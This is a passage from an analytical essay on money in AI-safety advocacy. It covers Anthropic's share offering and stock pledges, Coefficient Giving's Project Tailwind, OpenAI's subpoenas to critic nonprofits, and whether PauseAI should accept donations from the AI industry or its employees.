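These gifts are better evidence of independence than those from Anthropic's staff. An Anthropic employee who gives to Public First supports a cause the company has already endorsed, whereas Cerón Uribe opposed a network that his company's president had funded and another OpenAI executive had helped found. The sums are still small, but a gift of $200,000 matters to Guardrails Alliance, which announced $1.65 million in new donations in mid-October, according to Hashim and Irwin.

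### The share offering and the pledges

Anthropic sold its shares to the public at $83 each, which valued the company at about $1.5 trillion. The shares closed at $87.64 on 23 November. *'Voluntary, revocable'* (Canelakes, 2026) describes several promises to give stock away, and the value of these promises changes with the share price.

| Promise | Value at $87.64 a share | Main limits |
|---|---|---|
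| Anthropic Public Benefit Fund | $74 billion | No political gifts or lobbying; no timetable |
| Shares pledged by employees | About $21 billion | Most cannot be sold or given away for up to 180 days |
| Anthropic's match for those shares | About $49 billion | Depends on employees keeping their pledges |
| Founders' pledge to give 80% of their shares | About $118 billion | Not binding; longest wait, up to a year |

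The employee and matching figures are adjusted from *TechCrunch* estimates that used a share price of about $95. About half of Anthropic's staff take part in its donation programme. The company adds three shares for each share that longer-serving employees pledge, and one for each share that newer staff pledge. Some of this money may take years to reach a working charity, because employees can put it into donor-advised funds, which have no deadline for paying it out.

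PauseAI expected to run out of money in October 2026, but the 180-day limit on selling Anthropic shares lasts until mid-May 2027 unless the company's results end it sooner. The founders must wait longest to sell their remaining shares, but they sold more than 23 million in the offering, according to WGCU's *Investors scramble for a piece of AI giant Anthropic in blockbuster IPO* (2026). At $83 each, those shares brought them about $1.9 billion before costs and tax. Public First says it spent a total of about a thirtieth of that amount on the midterms.

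Nobody knows how much will go to AI safety. UA.News' *Anthropic’s IPO could direct up to $156 billion to charity* cites *TechCrunch* interviews suggesting that groups linked to effective altruism and AI safety research are likely recipients. If 1% of the employees' shares and the match went to AI safety, the field would get about $700 million. If public advocacy got 1% of that, it would get about $7 million, twice PauseAI's largest proposed annual budget.

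AI-industry donors also gave about $40 million to help farm animals in the first seven months of 2026, Fortune (2026) reported, citing Lewis Bollard of Coefficient Giving. That is more than 60 times what PauseAI spent in its first three years.

The match favours research over lobbying because it covers only gifts to 501(c)(3) charities. If a longer-serving employee pledges $1 million in shares to a research institute, the institute receives $4 million including the match. At the same after-tax cost, the high earner in the earlier tax example could give about $552,000 in shares to a 501(c)(4). Lobbying would therefore have to achieve about 7.2 times as much per dollar to be the better choice, compared with 1.81 times without the match. PauseAI US is a charity, so an employee who prefers protest should in principle be able to have a gift to it matched.

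### Project Tailwind and the flood

Coefficient Giving expects this money and wants more organisations to exist before it arrives, since an organisation needs time to hire and plan before it can use a large gift well. Its Project Tailwind looks for people to start ambitious AI safety groups and funds them. Coefficient Giving thinks many employees of the leading AI companies could do more good by founding their own projects. Tailwind does not provide a way for them to donate their shares.

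In *The Flood*, Leicht expects AI company employees with sudden fortunes to look for ways to influence AI policy and to find only a handful of Washington groups able to use large sums. Most of these groups share a strategy of blocking weak federal laws now in the hope of getting better ones later. He worries that donors could either give these groups more than they can use sensibly, provoking a backlash, or give nothing. He wants donors to build new groups with different ideas and allies in both parties.

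Leicht's example is the Great American AI Act, a draft bill from Representatives Lori Trahan and Jay Obernolte. It would have turned the strongest state safety laws into federal law and given the government's AI testing centre secure funding. In return, it would have overridden many state laws on AI development. Safety groups rejected it, and Americans for Responsible Innovation, which has ties to the Public First network, ran advertisements against Trahan. Leicht fears that other politicians will conclude that they will face a hostile campaign if they make any compromise on AI. He admits that he liked the bill, and he doubts it would have passed.

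Leicht has warned that a popular movement could damage reasonable safety groups, but a wider range of organisations would presumably have to include one for donors who want a pause, such as PauseAI US. Few groups in Washington call for a pause. Tailwind may produce more variety, but Coefficient Giving chooses whom it funds, so groups that its staff dislike will still need other donors.

Some backlash has already begun. After Brockman said he had no plans to give Leading the Future more money, Representative Greg Casar, a strong supporter of AI regulation, urged Democrats to "reject AI billionaires' money", according to Common Dreams' *'Stand With the People'*. He was attacking the industry's network, but taken literally, his advice might also require candidates to refuse help from Public First. New money for AI safety could then make its recipients less welcome among politicians who agree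 with them.

Sudden wealth can also attract people who only pretend to share a funder's goals. In *The funding conversation we left unfinished*, jenn (2025) recalls that in the months before FTX collapsed, an Effective Altruism Forum user warned that people were telling each other to fake an interest in the cause to get a grant. The collapse cut that discussion short. Coefficient Giving now says it has a large budget and too few grantmakers, and a funder in that position could easily have the same problem.

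### OpenAI's subpoenas

In 2025 OpenAI used subpoenas in Elon Musk's lawsuit against the company to ask its critics who was funding them. NBC News reported that at least seven non-profits had received subpoenas. They included FLI; the Midas Project, which monitors AI companies; and Encode, which had campaigned for California's AI safety law SB 53.

OpenAI said it wanted to know whether Musk, who owns a rival AI company, was behind the criticism. It had some reason to ask, because Encode had supported part of Musk's case in court and FLI had received money from him years earlier. But its demands went well beyond funding, to Encode's communications about SB 53 and the Midas Project's contacts with journalists, politicians and former OpenAI employees. Encode and the Midas Project both said Musk did not fund them.

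A small charity may have to pay a lawyer several thousand dollars to answer such a demand, even if it has nothing to hide. For a group with PauseAI's average budget of under $200,000 a year, a $20,000 legal bill would be more than a tenth of annual spending. A group can answer the fair part of OpenAI's question in advance by publishing a list of its donors, though this would not have stopped the company from asking for private conversations.

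### Does the money change what groups ask for?

Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (2026) treats money from Anthropic and from OpenAI's leaders as parts of the same problem. It counts more than $180 million that AI companies, executives and investors gave to political groups before the midterms, and argues that a few people with a stake in AI are buying influence over how the government regulates it. That is a reasonable objection to how American elections work, but a donor who cares mainly about which rules governments adopt also has to consider which rules the recipients support.

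| Organisation | AI-linked money | What it asks for |
|---|---|---|
| Leading the Future | Andreessen Horowitz, the Brockmans | Light national rules that override state laws |
| Guardrails Alliance | OpenAI employees | More regulation and accountability |
| Public First Action | Anthropic and, through its super PACs, some of Anthropic's staff | Transparency, rules on AI-enabled weapons and cyberattacks, chip export controls |
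| PauseAI | Its largest donor, FLI, takes none from AI companies | A treaty that halts the most advanced development |

Anthropic does not seem to be spending money to get weak rules. In July the company called for rules that it would have to follow itself. It said governments should be able to check companies' safety claims, fine companies that break the rules, and slow or block the release of models that pose a serious risk of catastrophe.

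A company can benefit from a costly rule if the rule costs its rivals more. If a testing law cost a rival $400 million but cost Anthropic $100 million, because Anthropic already runs most of the tests, Anthropic would lose money but gain an advantage over that rival. The export controls that Anthropic and Public First Action both support would also hold back Chinese competitors, whether or not they improve safety. Anthropic says its policies are not meant for its own benefit, but its interests and its stated beliefs both give it reason to support these measures, so its support reveals little about its motives.

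Anthropic and PauseAI differ most clearly on training. Anthropic would let a government block the release of a dangerous model, while PauseAI's treaty would stop a company from training it. Leicht points out that companies can use their best models internally instead of releasing them. A law that covers only releases would still allow this. Anthropic also wants Public First Action to help keep America ahead in the AI race, which is hard to combine with a treaty under which the United States and China both stop.

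No group in the table that depends heavily on company money asks for a pause. This could be because the money discourages groups from asking for one, or because companies fund only people who already disagree with a pause. Public First Action's history favours the second explanation. Americans for Responsible Innovation, which Carson also leads, was fighting attempts to override state AI laws in 2025, before Anthropic's first gift. PauseAI likewise demanded a pause before it received FLI's grant. Choosing groups for their existing views still affects the debate, because it makes the milder groups much richer than the others.

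Donors could get better evidence than anyone has now of Public First Action's independence from Anthropic by comparing what the group asks for before and after each large gift. They could also check whether it criticises Anthropic when the company breaks a promise, and what it does when a rule would hurt Anthropic more than its rivals. According to the Russian-language *Anthropic готовит политическую кампанию против Big Tech перед выборами в США* (2026), the group's plans for 2027 are to seek federal AI laws that leave states free to make their own, help candidates who support AI safety, and fight the industry's political campaigns. These plans don't test its independence, because Anthropic has publicly supported similar policies.

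### Whether PauseAI should take industry money

Google's free advertising carries little risk for PauseAI, but cash from Anthropic would be riskier. PauseAI wants to stop Anthropic's main work, so supporters would reasonably ask what the company expected in return.

Gifts from employees are harder to judge. A blanket ban would exclude people like Cerón Uribe, who know the companies well and may be risking their careers. But accepting the money could look hypocritical, especially for PauseAI US, given Elmore's criticism of people who work at AI companies. Her criticism might also discourage an Anthropic engineer who agrees with her about the danger from donating.

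A clear public rule would help both sides. PauseAI could, for example, refuse money from AI companies but accept it from their employees if it published every large gift with the donor's name and employer. This would be a small change, since it already publishes who gave how much. Its survival budget of $300,000 a year is also small, at about one dollar for every $70,000 that Anthropic's employees have pledged.
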